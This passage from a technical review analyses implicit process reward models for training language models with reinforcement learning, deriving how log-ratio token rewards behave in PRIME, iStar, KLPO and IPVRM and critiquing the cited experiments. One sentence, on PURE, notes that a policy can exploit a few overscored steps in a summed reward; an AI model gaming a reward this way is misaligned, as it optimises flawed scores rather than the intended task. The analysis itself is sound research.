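The learned reward therefore encourages the policy to move away from the reference, provided that it moves towards $\pi_\phi$. Adding a KL penalty with the same $\beta$ would cancel the first term and leave $\mathbb{E}[R] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_\phi)$, the ordinary KL-regularised objective with the reward model in place of the reference. If $\pi_\phi$ were exactly $\pi^*$, the best policy for that objective would be proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}} \exp(2R/\beta)$, which is the optimum of the original objective with a KL weight of $\beta/2$. PRIME has no such penalty, so its objective keeps the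 term that rewards distance from the reference.

### Value or reward

The baseline argument changes how one of PRIME's main ablations should be interpreted. Cui and colleagues tested whether an implicit PRM works better as a value model, which predicts how well an answer will turn out, or as a reward model. They compared four advantages, all with $\gamma = 1$. The averages are for the same seven benchmarks as before.

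| Variant | Advantage of token $t$ | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | $R$ | 36.0 |
| With a separate value network (PPO) | $R - V(s_t)$ | 35.8 |
| Implicit PRM as value | $R - q_\phi(s_t)$ | 36.6 |
| Implicit PRM as reward | $R + r_\phi(x,y) - q_\phi(s_t)$ | 37.8 |

I have written the last advantage using the identity above to make the variants easier to compare; the paper gives it as $R$ plus the sum of the remaining token rewards. The value and reward variants contain the same prefix term and differ by $r_\phi(x,y)$, the learned reward of the whole answer.

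Cui and colleagues measured the effect of adding a learned *outcome* reward, which was 1.2 points on the benchmarks, though they conclude that process reward models work better than value models in reinforcement learning. The other three variants have the same expected gradient before clipping because they differ only in their baselines, so their similar results are unsurprising.

The implicit PRM was also a poor baseline for $R$ on its own, because its learned value is always zero at the bare prompt. A good baseline would start near the policy's success rate on the problem.

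The paper doesn't test a fifth variant, with advantage $R + r_\phi(x,y)$, which would use the learned reward without any token-level information. If this variant did as well as PRIME, the step rewards would have contributed nothing beyond an outcome score.

### Discounting, clipping and other complications

The argument so far applies to training with samples from the current policy, no discounting and no average token reward $b^i$. Changing any of these conditions gives the token rewards some influence on the direction of training.

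Discounting has the largest effect. Writing each token reward as a change in $q_\phi$ and collecting terms gives

$$\sum_{u=t}^{T} \gamma^{u-t} r_u = -q_\phi(s_t) + (1-\gamma) \sum_{u=t+1}^{T} \gamma^{u-t-1} q_\phi(s_u) + \gamma^{T-t}\, r_\phi(x,y).$$

The prefix term is still a baseline. The other two terms are a weighted average of the learned values of all later prefixes, ending with the finished answer. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and 300 tokens before the end, the finished answer has a weight of only 5%, and most of the rest goes to prefixes within roughly the next hundred tokens. Intermediate values then affect how the policy is trained, and errors in them can push it in the wrong direction. At $\gamma = 0$, each token gets credit only for its own log-ratio.

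PRIME takes four gradient steps on each batch of samples, and during the last three the policy differs from the one that generated the samples. The probability ratio in the loss corrects for this at each token, so without clipping, the prefix term would still average to zero. But clipping removes some tokens from the gradient, which ones depends on the sign of their advantage, and subtracting $q_\phi(s_t)$ can flip that sign.

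The average token reward $b^i$ introduces a preference about length. PRIME subtracts it once for every remaining token, and the number of remaining tokens depends on what the policy writes next. With $\gamma = 1$ and no clipping, the expected gradient from the token rewards becomes

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}[b]\, \nabla\, \mathbb{E}[T].$$

Early in training, the policy is close to the reference, so the average log-ratio is negative. If $b = -0.0005$, subtracting it from each token's reward adds 0.5 to the total reward of a 1,000-token answer. This roughly offsets the penalty on long answers from negative token rewards, but it also means that PRIME is not optimising the learned reward alone.

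The GRPO version also rescales the rewards. It divides each token's reward by the standard deviation, across answers, of the average token reward. Suppose this standard deviation is 0.001 and a 1,000-token answer earns 0.001 more per token than the others. With leave-one-out baselines, its token rewards add up to about 1, the same size as the outcome reward. Under the printed GRPO formula, they add up to about 1,000. If the experiments followed that formula, the learned reward from $\pi_\phi$ would have dominated the outcome reward, and the comparison between algorithms partly reflects how heavily each one weighted the learned reward.

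Adding up the scores of an ordinary process reward model causes a different problem. Wang and colleagues explain that errors accumulate in the sum, so a policy can exploit a few steps whose scores are too high. A method called PURE avoids this by using the lowest step reward as the return for every step up to and including the worst one, and zero for later steps. Log-ratio rewards don't accumulate errors in the same way, because their sum simplifies to $r_\phi(x,y) - q_\phi(s_t)$. Applying PURE's rule to them would lose both that protection and the guarantee that the division into steps doesn't change the expected gradient.

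### Agents that act over many turns

An agent on a shopping website may take a dozen actions before it is scored on whether it bought the right item. The text of each action, including the agent's reasoning, can run to hundreds of tokens. For such tasks, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed iStar, which rewards whole actions, in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*. They argue that rewarding each token separately is too noisy over such long texts. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) likewise works with whole turns of a dialogue, and gives the high variance of token-level credit as a reason for stabilising the signal.

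iStar samples several attempts at each task and pairs successful ones with unsuccessful ones. The reward model $\pi_\phi$ learns from these pairs with the DPO loss. Its reference is $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the policy that produced the attempts, so the reference changes throughout training. The reward for a whole action $a_t$ is

$$r_\phi(a_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

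The method then computes two advantages. The *episode advantage* compares the outcome of an attempt with the outcomes of the others in its group, as in GRPO. The *step advantage* compares the reward of one action with the rewards of all the actions in the group. Both comparisons subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation. The advantage used for training is the episode advantage plus $\alpha$ times the step advantage, where $\alpha$ is a chosen weight. The method again uses no KL penalty.

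In contrast to PRIME, iStar does not add up the rewards of later actions. Each action gets only its own, so nothing cancels, and the way $\pi_\phi$ divides credit among the actions affects the expected gradient directly. We can work out that effect for the first gradient step on a batch, when $\pi_\theta = \pi_{\text{old}}$. Apart from the normalisation,

$$\mathbb{E}_{a_t \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(a_t)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\big] = -\beta\, \nabla\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_\phi(\cdot \mid s_t)\big).$$

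The step advantage therefore pulls the policy towards the reward model $\pi_\phi$ in every situation the agent encounters. In effect, $\pi_\phi$ learns from pairs of attempts which actions to prefer, and the policy learns to imitate $\pi_\phi$.

Liu and colleagues tested iStar on WebShop, the online shopping task, and on VisualSokoban, an image-based version of the box-pushing puzzle. The table shows success rates over three training runs with 7-billion-parameter models. GiGPO assigns credit by comparing actions taken from identical states.

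| Method | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.5 | 14.1 |
| RLOO, outcome reward only | 77.4 ± 1.1 | 86.3 ± 0.6 |
| PRIME | 81.5 ± 1.8 | — |
| GiGPO | 84.1 ± 3.9 | 85.9 ± 2.6 |
| RLOO with iStar | 86.5 ± 2.8 | 91.7 ± 1.2 |

On WebShop, PRIME kept pace at first, then stalled and fluctuated sharply. iStar's five-point lead over PRIME is fairly convincing for three runs, but its lead over GiGPO is within the spread of the runs. Each method's score is its best on validation, so every figure is somewhat optimistic. Liu and colleagues left PRIME out of VisualSokoban because they said it works only with right-or-wrong outcomes. But PRIME's cross-entropy loss accepts any label between 0 and 1, and Cui and colleagues used it with the fraction of tests that a program passed.

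Liu and colleagues attribute PRIME's difficulties to its token-level rewards. But their method also differs from PRIME in its loss, reference, normalisation and whether it adds up later rewards, so comparing the two can't isolate the cause. Their ablations come closer to isolating it, though each was run only once.

| Variant | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO, outcome reward only | 76.6 | 85.9 |
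| Learned rewards merged into the outcome reward | 81.3 | 88.3 |
| Learned rewards for each token | 82.0 | 89.1 |
| iStar | 89.1 | 93.0 |

The merged variant adds the step rewards to the outcome before computing any advantage. If this means adding their total to the attempt's outcome, the variant is close to the test missing from the PRIME paper, because it uses the learned reward without dividing it among the actions. It achieved a little over a third of iStar's gain on both tasks. If so, step-level credit would account for the rest, which makes this the best evidence so far that such credit helps in reinforcement learning, though it comes from single runs.

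Besides noise, credit assignment could explain the gap between token rewards and action rewards. If each token received only its own reward, a token that set up a good action later in the same turn would get no credit for it. Rewarding the action as a whole gives all its tokens credit for the result.

iStar also improved results in SOTOPIA, where an agent pursues a social goal in conversation with another language model and GPT-4o grades its success from 0 to 10. In the hard scenarios, the score of a Llama model rose from 7.92 to 8.06 in conversation with itself and from 6.68 to 7.16 with GPT-4o. The paper reports these as improvements of 14% and 48%, apparently reading differences of 0.14 and 0.48 as percentages. The relative gains are about 2% and 7%. As Oh and colleagues note, with unpredictable replies like these the log-ratio no longer recovers the exact reward, whatever the quality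 of the training.

### Fitting the identity to the policy itself

PRIME and iStar both train a second language model to obtain rewards for the first. By the central relation, the policy's own log-ratios add up to the outcome reward minus the soft value of the prompt at the optimum of the KL-regularised objective. A more direct method is to train the policy to satisfy this equation, which requires no separate reward model.

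Nachum and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, took this approach before it had anything to do with language models. Their algorithm, *path consistency learning*, trains a policy together with a network $V_\psi$ that estimates soft values. For any stretch of a path from $s_i$ to $s_j$, it measures how far the two are from agreeing. In the notation used here, without discounting and with the only reward at the end, the error is

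$$C_{i:j} = V_\psi(s_j) - V_\psi(s_i) - \sum_{t=i}^{j-1} \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)},$$

with $R(x,y)$ in place of $V_\psi(s_j)$ if the stretch reaches the end. Training minimises the sum of $\tfrac{1}{2}C^2$ over many stretches. Since the exact solution has zero error on *every* path, the algorithm can learn from old samples stored in a buffer as well as from new ones.

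The 2017 version used an entropy bonus, which corresponds to a uniform reference. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that Trust-PCL, a 2018 successor, replaced this bonus with relative entropy, which is the KL divergence, and became more stable while still learning from old data. The same text describes soft Q-learning as the special case in which each stretch is a single step.

*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, from autumn 2026, applies a similar idea to language-model agents and calls the resulting family of methods KLPO. Its starting point is that episodes with tools can last for minutes, so training systems often learn from samples that an older version of the policy generated. The usual correction weights each sample by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the older one. Over a long answer, these weights become extreme. If the current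 policy gives each of 1,000 tokens 1.01 times the probability that the older one did, the weight is $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000.

KLPO uses the policy that wrote the samples, $\mu$, as the reference. For whole responses, it minimises the squared error in the summed identity:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} - R(x,y) + c(x)\right)^2\right].$$

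The ratio of probabilities appears only inside a logarithm, so a ratio of 21,000 becomes about 10. The gradient of this loss is the negative of the KL-regularised objective's gradient, but without the weight $\pi_\theta/\mu$. The loss and the objective lead to the same optimum if the model is flexible enough to represent it. Otherwise, they may lead to different approximations.

The constant $c(x)$ should be $\beta \log Z(x)$, which is again the awkward quantity. KLPO treats it as a free parameter and, for each problem, uses the value that makes the loss smallest:

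$$c_\theta(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\big[R(x,y)\big] + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\mu(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The loss is then the variance, across responses to the same problem, of the difference between $R$ and the log-ratio reward, divided by $2\beta$. With two responses, it is zero when the difference in their log-ratio rewards equals the difference in their outcomes. The earlier method REBEL is based on the same condition. DPO compares the same log-ratios but keeps pushing them further apart, while this loss is lowest when the log-ratio rewards of a right and a wrong answer differ by exactly 1. With only one response, the variance is always zero, so the model learns nothing unless the constant comes from somewhere else.

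This version gives every token in a response the same weight in the gradient. It enforces only the total of the step rewards. That total guarantees the correct division among tokens if the fit is perfect on every possible response, but not otherwise.

A token-level version of KLPO works with one response per problem. At each prefix, it aims for the distribution

$$\pi^+(y_t \mid s_t) \propto \mu(y_t \mid s_t)\, \exp\big(A^{\mu}(s_t, y_t)/\beta\big),$$

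where $A^\mu$ is the ordinary advantage under the policy that wrote the samples. Estimating the advantage would normally require a value network. The paper proves that the final reward can take its place without biasing the gradient, which becomes

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(R(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(y_t \mid s_t)}\right) \tilde{g}_t\right].$$

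Here $\tilde{g}_t$ is the gradient of the chosen token's log-probability minus the average of this gradient over tokens drawn from $\mu$. Without this subtraction, even a constant reward would push the policy in some direction, because the samples come from a different policy. One extra token drawn from $\mu$ at each prefix gives an unbiased estimate of the average. The second term in the brackets weakens the update as the token's probability approaches its target. Random replies from tools add noise but no bias.

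However, the token-level target differs from the soft-optimal policy. In the A/B example, with the original reference as $\mu$, methods A and B have advantages of +0.3 and −0.3. At $\beta = 1$, the token-level target picks A 64.6% of the time, close to the soft-optimal 63.9%. At $\beta = 0.1$, it picks A 99.8% of the time, compared with 80% for the soft-optimal policy. After training, the policy's log-ratios would therefore measure ordinary progress, up to a constant at each prefix, rather than changes in soft value. The paper shows that replacing the ordinary advantages with optimal soft values would recover the soft-optimal target, but those values are unknown.

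In both versions, the reference also changes during training. Each new set of samples defines a new target, and a batch that mixes samples from several past policies leads to a compromise between their targets. Because the reference is repeatedly replaced, the pull towards the original model weakens over time. The results so far are theoretical, and the paper lists large-scale experiments as a next step.

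## When the learned step rewards misplace credit, and training on every prefix instead

An implicit PRM can assign the correct total reward to every response in its training data and still credit the wrong tokens. If its reward were correct on *every possible* response, up to a constant for the prompt, the model would equal the soft-optimal policy and all its token rewards would be correct. But the training data contain only a few responses to each prompt, and each response constrains only the sum of its token rewards.

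### One total, many divisions

In the A/B example at $\beta = 1$, suppose the data contain one right answer by method A and one wrong answer by method B, and a reward model has learned the correct totals for both, +0.380 and −0.620. These totals fix the probabilities of the two responses at 0.585 and 0.215. The two responses missing from the data share the remaining 0.200, but the data do not determine the split.

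| Where the remaining 0.200 goes | A | Right answer after A | B | Wrong answer after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided as in $\pi^*$ | +0.245 | +0.135 | −0.325 | −0.295 |
| Almost all to a wrong answer by A | +0.451 | −0.071 | −0.843 | +0.223 |
| Almost all to a right answer by B | +0.157 | +0.223 | −0.186 | −0.434 |

All three models fit the data perfectly, but the second model assigns a negative reward to the token that gives the right answer and a positive reward to the token that gives the wrong answer.

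The errors are limited here because the two sampled responses take up 80% of the probability. Real samples take up almost none of it. Suppose the reference gives a 400-token answer an average log-probability of −0.25 per token, and training with $\beta = 0.05$ has fixed the answer's total reward, $r$. The probability of the first half must be at least that of the whole answer and at most 1, so the learned value at the halfway point can lie anywhere from $r - 2.5$ to $+2.5$, although the total difference between a right and a wrong answer should be 1.

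The training gradient doesn't favour any division either, because both DPO and cross-entropy multiply the gradient of every token's log-probability in an answer by the same number. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* calls this uniform assignment. Tokens end up with different rewards because some occur more often in right answers than in wrong ones, and because the network applies what it learns in one context to others. A token can therefore get credit for formatting that happens to be more common in right answers.

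### Learning words instead of meanings

Log-ratio reward models appear to generalise worse than explicit ones, which compute the reward with a separate output layer. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained both kinds on human preferences, using models of 2 and 7 billion parameters. On held-out data from the training source, the two were about equal, with the explicit model more accurate in 52% of comparisons. On data from other sources, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of comparisons. The log-ratio model's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and by 7% at most.

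*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* traces the difference to how a training step on one pair of responses changes the reward of another response. The paper simplifies the problem by keeping the network's hidden states fixed and training only the output layer. Let $h^+$ and $h^-$ be the hidden states after the preferred and rejected responses, and $h'$ the hidden state after some third response. For an explicit model, one step changes the third response's reward by

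$$\Delta r' = \eta\, g\, \langle h',\, h^+ - h^- \rangle,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g > 0$ is larger when the model ranks the pair badly. Only the hidden states matter. Since they largely encode meaning, a response that means the same as the preferred one gains reward even if it shares no words with it.

For a log-ratio model, the change is a sum over all pairs of one token $a$ from the third response and one token $b$ from a training response. Each pair contributes the similarity of the hidden states before the two tokens, multiplied by a coefficient:

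$$\rho(a, b) = \mathbb{1}[a = b] - \pi_\phi(a \mid s_b) - \pi_\phi(b \mid s_a) + \sum_{v} \pi_\phi(v \mid s_a)\, \pi_\phi(v \mid s_b).$$

$s_a$ and $s_b$ are the prefixes before the two tokens. The contributions count positively for the preferred response and negatively for the rejected one. Suppose that at both prefixes the model gives "correct" and "right" a probability of 0.45 each and some other word 0.10. If the preferred response contains "correct", the coefficient is +0.515 for "correct" in the third response and −0.485 for "right". Raising the reward of one synonym therefore lowers that of the other by almost as much, because more probability for one word leaves less for the other.

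In the simplest case, every training response is a single token, and a DPO step changes only the output weights of the two tokens in the pair. Two tokens that never occur in training keep their relative probabilities, so their rewards stay equal and the model cannot rank them. The paper proves that this holds however well the hidden states separate good answers from bad ones. An explicit model can rank the same tokens correctly if the hidden states separate them.

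The first experiment used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. The preferred responses expressed agreement in four fixed wordings, and the rejected ones expressed disagreement in four others. Both kinds of reward model became perfectly accurate on these wordings, even with new prompts. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the log-ratio models were right about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing, as one would expect from negative coefficients.

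Results on realistic data were more mixed. The paper trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on either chat preferences or mathematics, and tested them on new data from the same source, on reworded data, and on other subjects. For the chat models, the reworded data were paraphrases and translations into French and Spanish.

| Training data | Test | Explicit model | Log-ratio model |
|---|---|---|---|
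| Chat | same source | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| Chat | different wording | 0.665 | 0.602 |
| Chat | mathematics and code | 0.621 | 0.720 |
| Mathematics | same source | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| Mathematics | different wording | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| Mathematics | chat and code | 0.505 | 0.517 |

In the fifth row, the log-ratio models fell to chance on mathematical responses from another dataset, while the explicit ones did not get worse. This should worry anyone who trains an implicit PRM on mathematics. The log-ratio models were clearly better in the third row, and the paper leaves the reason to future work. Both kinds were close to guessing in the last row, so their tie there is little evidence about which is better.

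The paper also rejects the popular explanation that a log-ratio model must learn to write good answers to judge them. In its experiment, models learned to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. The log-ratio model judged 99.3% of test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, but it could not produce any correct cycles.

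A model's ability to judge responses is still linked to its ability to write them. If every right response has a reward at least $\delta$ above every wrong one, the odds of writing a right response must be at least $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times as high as under the reference. A model that almost never succeeds may still fail nearly every time after this increase, but one that starts out solving 45% of problems must end up solving more. The implicit PRMs lost accuracy on MATH, as described earlier, so they can't have scored every possible right response above every wrong one.

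These experiments measured rewards for whole responses, so they are only indirect evidence about step rewards. But a step reward sums the same log-ratios over fewer tokens, and there is no obvious reason it would depend less on wording.

### Noise where the text could go several ways

In *Se-DPO*, Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) tracked the token rewards of chat models during DPO training. Over the second half of training, rewards tended to fluctuate more at positions where the reference model had higher *entropy*, which is high when many next tokens are plausible (rank correlation 0.86). Only 56% of the tokens with the largest rewards at an early stage were still among the largest late in training. Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier finding that DPO can give too much weight to punctuation and line breaks, and suggest that such rewards belong to the early stage.

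Part of this fluctuation may be learning rather than noise, because the log-ratio can change more where the reference model is uncertain. No probability exceeds 1, so a token's reward is at most $\beta \log(1/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. This limit is $0.01\beta$ for a token with a reference probability of 0.99 and $2.3\beta$ for one with a probability of 0.1. Nearly all positive credit therefore has to go to uncertain positions, such as the choice of a method, which are also where the estimates are least stable.

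Zhao and colleagues respond by weighting the tokens in the DPO loss. If $r_t$ is a token's true reward and $\sigma_t^2$ the variance of its estimate, the weights that minimise the variance of the weighted sum, for a fixed amount of signal $\sum_t c_t |r_t|$, are

$$c_t \propto \frac{|r_t|}{\sigma_t^2}.$$

Neither quantity is known, so a small network sets each weight from the size of the current log-ratio and the reference's entropy. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way won 50.6% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, a test of following instructions, against 40.8% for ordinary DPO. Its score on another test, MT-Bench, fell from 8.2 to 6.9. The theory also no longer holds exactly, because the intermediate values don't cancel when the weights differ. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and treat it as an approximation.

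*Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* presents P2T, which derives token rewards from an existing process reward model rather than from log-ratios. P2T estimates how much that model's score would change if each token in turn were replaced with an empty one. One forward and one backward pass approximate this change for all tokens. Reinforcement learning with these rewards matched the best accuracy of outcome-only training in a quarter to a third of the steps, but the quality of the rewards is limited by that of the process reward model.

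### Measuring the value of each prefix

The most direct remedy for missing information is to collect it. Zhang and colleagues estimated the soft value of each prefix separately by sampling completions, which gives one constraint per step instead of one per answer. If $k$ of $n$ completions are correct, the estimate is

$$\hat{V}(s) = \beta \log \frac{k\, e^{1/\beta} + (n - k)}{n}.$$

Zhang and colleagues then trained an ordinary classifier to predict these values at the end of each step. Producing the labels takes the same compute as producing *Math-Shepherd*'s, because only the last calculation differs. With 15 solutions per problem and 16 completions per step, they collected about 1.5 million step labels from each of two models, which implies about 24 million completions per model.

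Missed successes bias these labels even when success is not especially rare. For a prefix with a 5% chance of success at $\beta = 0.1$, the value used for one of the two datasets, the exact soft value is 0.70, but the average label is 0.42. The reward model therefore learns to undervalue difficult prefixes.

The earlier best-of-N results showed small gains for these labels. Zhang and colleagues also used the reward models to select training data. Each policy generated 16 answers to every question and then trained on the highest-scoring one. The table shows the policies' accuracy on MATH after this training.

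| Policy | Before | Fraction correct as label | Any correct as label | Soft value as label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 28.6 | 30.4 | 31.5 | 32.5 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 42.8 | 42.8 | 43.8 | 44.7 |

The soft-value labels did best for both policies, beating the next best by about one point. The standard deviations are between 0.4 and 0.8, so the advantage is modest but consistent.

Measured values also depend on the model that wrote the completions. When a stronger model wrote the candidate answers, its accuracy rose from 66.2% for a single sample to 69.1% for the best of 4, but only to 70.4% for the best of 64. Zhang and colleagues suspect that labels from a weak model penalise steps that the weak model can't complete but a stronger one could.

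### Using the final outcome as a label for every prefix

*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* labels every prefix of an answer by whether the full answer turns out right, which requires no extra sampling. The text after any prefix is one random completion by the same policy, so the label is a single noisy observation of the prefix's chance of success. An individual label can be misleading about a step, because a right answer may contain an early mistake that the policy later corrected. Over many answers, though, the average label is a correct estimate of the chance of success.

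The paper calls its model IPVRM, for implicit prefix-value reward model. It keeps the log-ratio form but divides the learned value $q_\phi$, the running total of the token rewards, by the number of tokens so far:

$$\bar{v}_t = \frac{1}{t}\, q_\phi(s_{t+1}).$$

It then applies cross-entropy to this score at every token, with the final outcome $R$ as the label:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big(R \log \sigma(\bar{v}_t - m) + (1 - R) \log \sigma(-\bar{v}_t - m)\Big)\right].$$

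The margin $m$ pushes the scores of right answers above $m$ and those of wrong answers below $-m$. The experiments used $m = 5$ and $\beta = 10$. Because $\beta$ is divided by $t$, its effective value at token 400 is 0.025, half the usual 0.05.

Without the margin, the loss for a prefix is lowest when $\sigma(\bar{v}_t)$ equals the chance of success $p$, so the target for $\bar{v}_t$ is the log-odds, $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives the target with a margin too:

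| Chance of success | Target, $m = 0$ | $\sigma$ of target | Target, $m = 5$ | $\sigma$ of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.6 | 4.31 | 0.987 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.9 | 7.08 | 0.999 |

The margin keeps the order of the prefixes but stretches small differences near one half, so, as the paper acknowledges, the score is no longer a probability. The training data also change the score's meaning because they contain one right and one wrong answer for each problem, which makes every problem look as if the policy solved it half the time.

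### Whether a log-ratio can reach this target

Even with the division by $t$, the log-ratio must satisfy the rule that probabilities sum to 1, so IPVRM's target generally can't be reached. Take $m = 0$ and a prefix with log-odds of 1, which is a 73% chance of success, and suppose the chance stays at 73% whichever token comes next. To keep the average $\bar{v}_t$ at 1, the running total must grow by 1. At $\beta = 10$, every possible next token would have to be $e^{0.1} = 1.105$ times as probable as under the reference, so the probabilities would add up to 1.105.

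The ceiling on rewards for right answers shows how large the problem is. Averaged over the right answers that the reference writes, the score after $t$ tokens obeys

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\bar{v}_t \mid \text{correct}\right] \le \frac{\beta}{t} \log \frac{1}{p},$$

where $p$ is the chance of success on the whole problem. At $\beta = 10$ and $p = 0.5$, this limit is 0.69 after 10 tokens and 0.017 after 400, while the loss asks for more than 5. A model can exceed the limit on the answers in its training data by memorising them, but even there it faces another one. If the reference gives an answer an average log-probability of −0.25 per token, $\bar{v}_t$ can't go above 2.5. IPVRM must therefore separate right from wrong mainly by pushing wrong answers down, as other log-ratio models do. That may be enough to put prefixes in a useful order.

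A second complication affects the step rewards. The paper uses changes in the running total $q_\phi$, not in the average that it trained. Let $\ell_t$ be the log-odds of success after $t$ tokens. If $\bar{v}_t$ did equal $\ell_t$, the reward for token $t$ would be

$$t\,\ell_t - (t-1)\,\ell_{t-1} = \ell_{t-1} + t\,(\ell_t - \ell_{t-1}).$$

A token that leaves the log-odds unchanged would receive a reward of $\ell_{t-1}$, which is positive in a promising answer and negative in a poor one. A token that raises the log-odds from 1.0 to 1.1 would receive a reward of 2 at position 10 and 41 at position 400. The paper rightly describes these rewards as a local signal rather than as changes in the probability of success.

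IPVRM's target is also the ordinary chance of success, not the soft value. For 0/1 outcomes, both rank prefixes in the same order, and the earlier formula converts the reference's chance of success $p(s)$ into $V^*(s)$ for any KL weight. A plain classifier with one output per prefix, trained on unfiltered reference samples with the same labels, could estimate $p(s)$ without any of these ceilings. The paper doesn't compare IPVRM with such a classifier. The log-ratio form is more restricted, but it scores every possible next token in a single pass, and the paper's training method depends on this.

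### Finding the first mistake

ProcessBench is a more direct test than best-of-N selection of whether a reward model credits the right steps. It contains solutions by various language models to problems from four mathematics collections, with the first wrong step marked in each solution that has one. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of how often a model finds the first mistake in a flawed solution and how often it reports no mistake in a correct one. The harmonic mean is low if either accuracy is low, so a model that clears 90% of correct solutions but finds the first mistake in only 15% of flawed ones scores 25.7.

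*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* trained all its reward models on answers from a fine-tuned policy. The table compares IPVRM with DPO and with the cross-entropy implicit PRM. The best-of-N figures are averages over two benchmarks and over 4, 16 and 64 candidates.

| Base model | F1, implicit PRM | F1, DPO | F1, IPVRM | Best-of-N, implicit PRM | Best-of-N, DPO | Best-of-N, IPVRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
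| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 39.1 | 25.1 | 26.3 | 28.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 | 8.4 | 7.7 | 8.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.0 | 31.9 | 38.3 | 20.3 | 19.9 | 20.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.2 | 42.4 | 45.6 | 46.7 | 46.7 | 46.8 |

IPVRM finds mistakes better in every case, but its lead over the implicit PRM shrinks from 13.7 points on the smallest model to 3.4 on the largest. In best-of-N selection, the lead almost disappears at 8 billion parameters. The two smallest implicit PRMs are worse at finding mistakes than EndoRM, a method that computes token rewards from the fine-tuned policy without training a reward model. EndoRM scores 30.6 with Qwen3-0.6B and 30.2 with Llama-3.2-1B.

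Misplaced credit is only one possible reason for the low scores. The training answers had explicit labels for actions such as "assess" and "verify", while the ProcessBench solutions have a different format. If log-ratio models depend heavily on wording, the difference in format alone could lower their scores. The experiment can't separate the two causes, and IPVRM may have helped with either.

IPVRM's gain is also hard to attribute to a single change, because IPVRM differs from the implicit PRM in its labels, length normalisation, margin and $\beta$. The margin is not the main cause, since F1 on Qwen3-0.6B was still 37.0 without it.

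Another ablation varied the weight given to early and late prefixes. Giving early prefixes more weight raised F1 from 39.1 to 40.1 but lowered best-of-N accuracy on MATH-500 from 45.2% to 43.1%. Giving late prefixes more weight lowered F1 to 37.2 and raised accuracy to 46.5%. Late prefixes contain most of the answer, so they help in judging it as a whole, while the first mistake has to be caught early.

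The method of scoring matters as well. One can score a step by the running total up to its end or by the log-ratios of its own tokens alone. The table above uses the second method, which was better for all three models on Qwen3-0.6B:

| Model | F1, running total | F1, single step |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit PRM | 23.8 | 25.4 |
| DPO | 23.2 | 27.8 |
| IPVRM | 32.1 | 39.1 |

IPVRM learned values of prefixes, but it works better on single steps. A low value for a prefix can mean only that the problem is hard, which may be true from the first line, so a sudden fall in value is better evidence of a mistake. The single-step score in the formula above also multiplies a change in the log-odds by its position in the answer, so a late fall affects it strongly.

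Gadetsky and colleagues provide further evidence that ranking answers and finding mistakes are different skills. They used several process reward models (PRMs) to choose among eight answers to each problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, on three benchmarks, and the models' scores hardly differed. The implicit PRMs averaged 60.1% with cross-entropy and 60.0% with DPO, while the others, including models trained on human step labels, scored between 60.0% and 60.8%. There was room to do better, since at least one of the eight answers was right for 69.1% of problems.

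The same team trained a 14-billion-parameter process reward model without step labels or final answers. It learned from the base model's judgements of where the first mistake lay in each solution, made by comparing several solutions at once. Its average F1 on ProcessBench was 48.4, compared with 37.2 for the base model judging each solution alone. The model is larger than any in the IPVRM study, so the scores aren't a fair comparison of methods, but they show that outcome labels are not the only alternative to step labels for learning to find mistakes.

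### Training on tokens that the policy did not write

*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* then used IPVRM in reinforcement learning. Ordinary training adjusts the probabilities of the tokens that the policy happened to write. The paper's method, DistRL, also scores the plausible alternatives at each position:

$$A(s_t, v) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(v \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(v \mid s_t)} \quad \text{for every token } v \text{ with } \pi_{\text{old}}(v \mid s_t) \ge 0.1,$$

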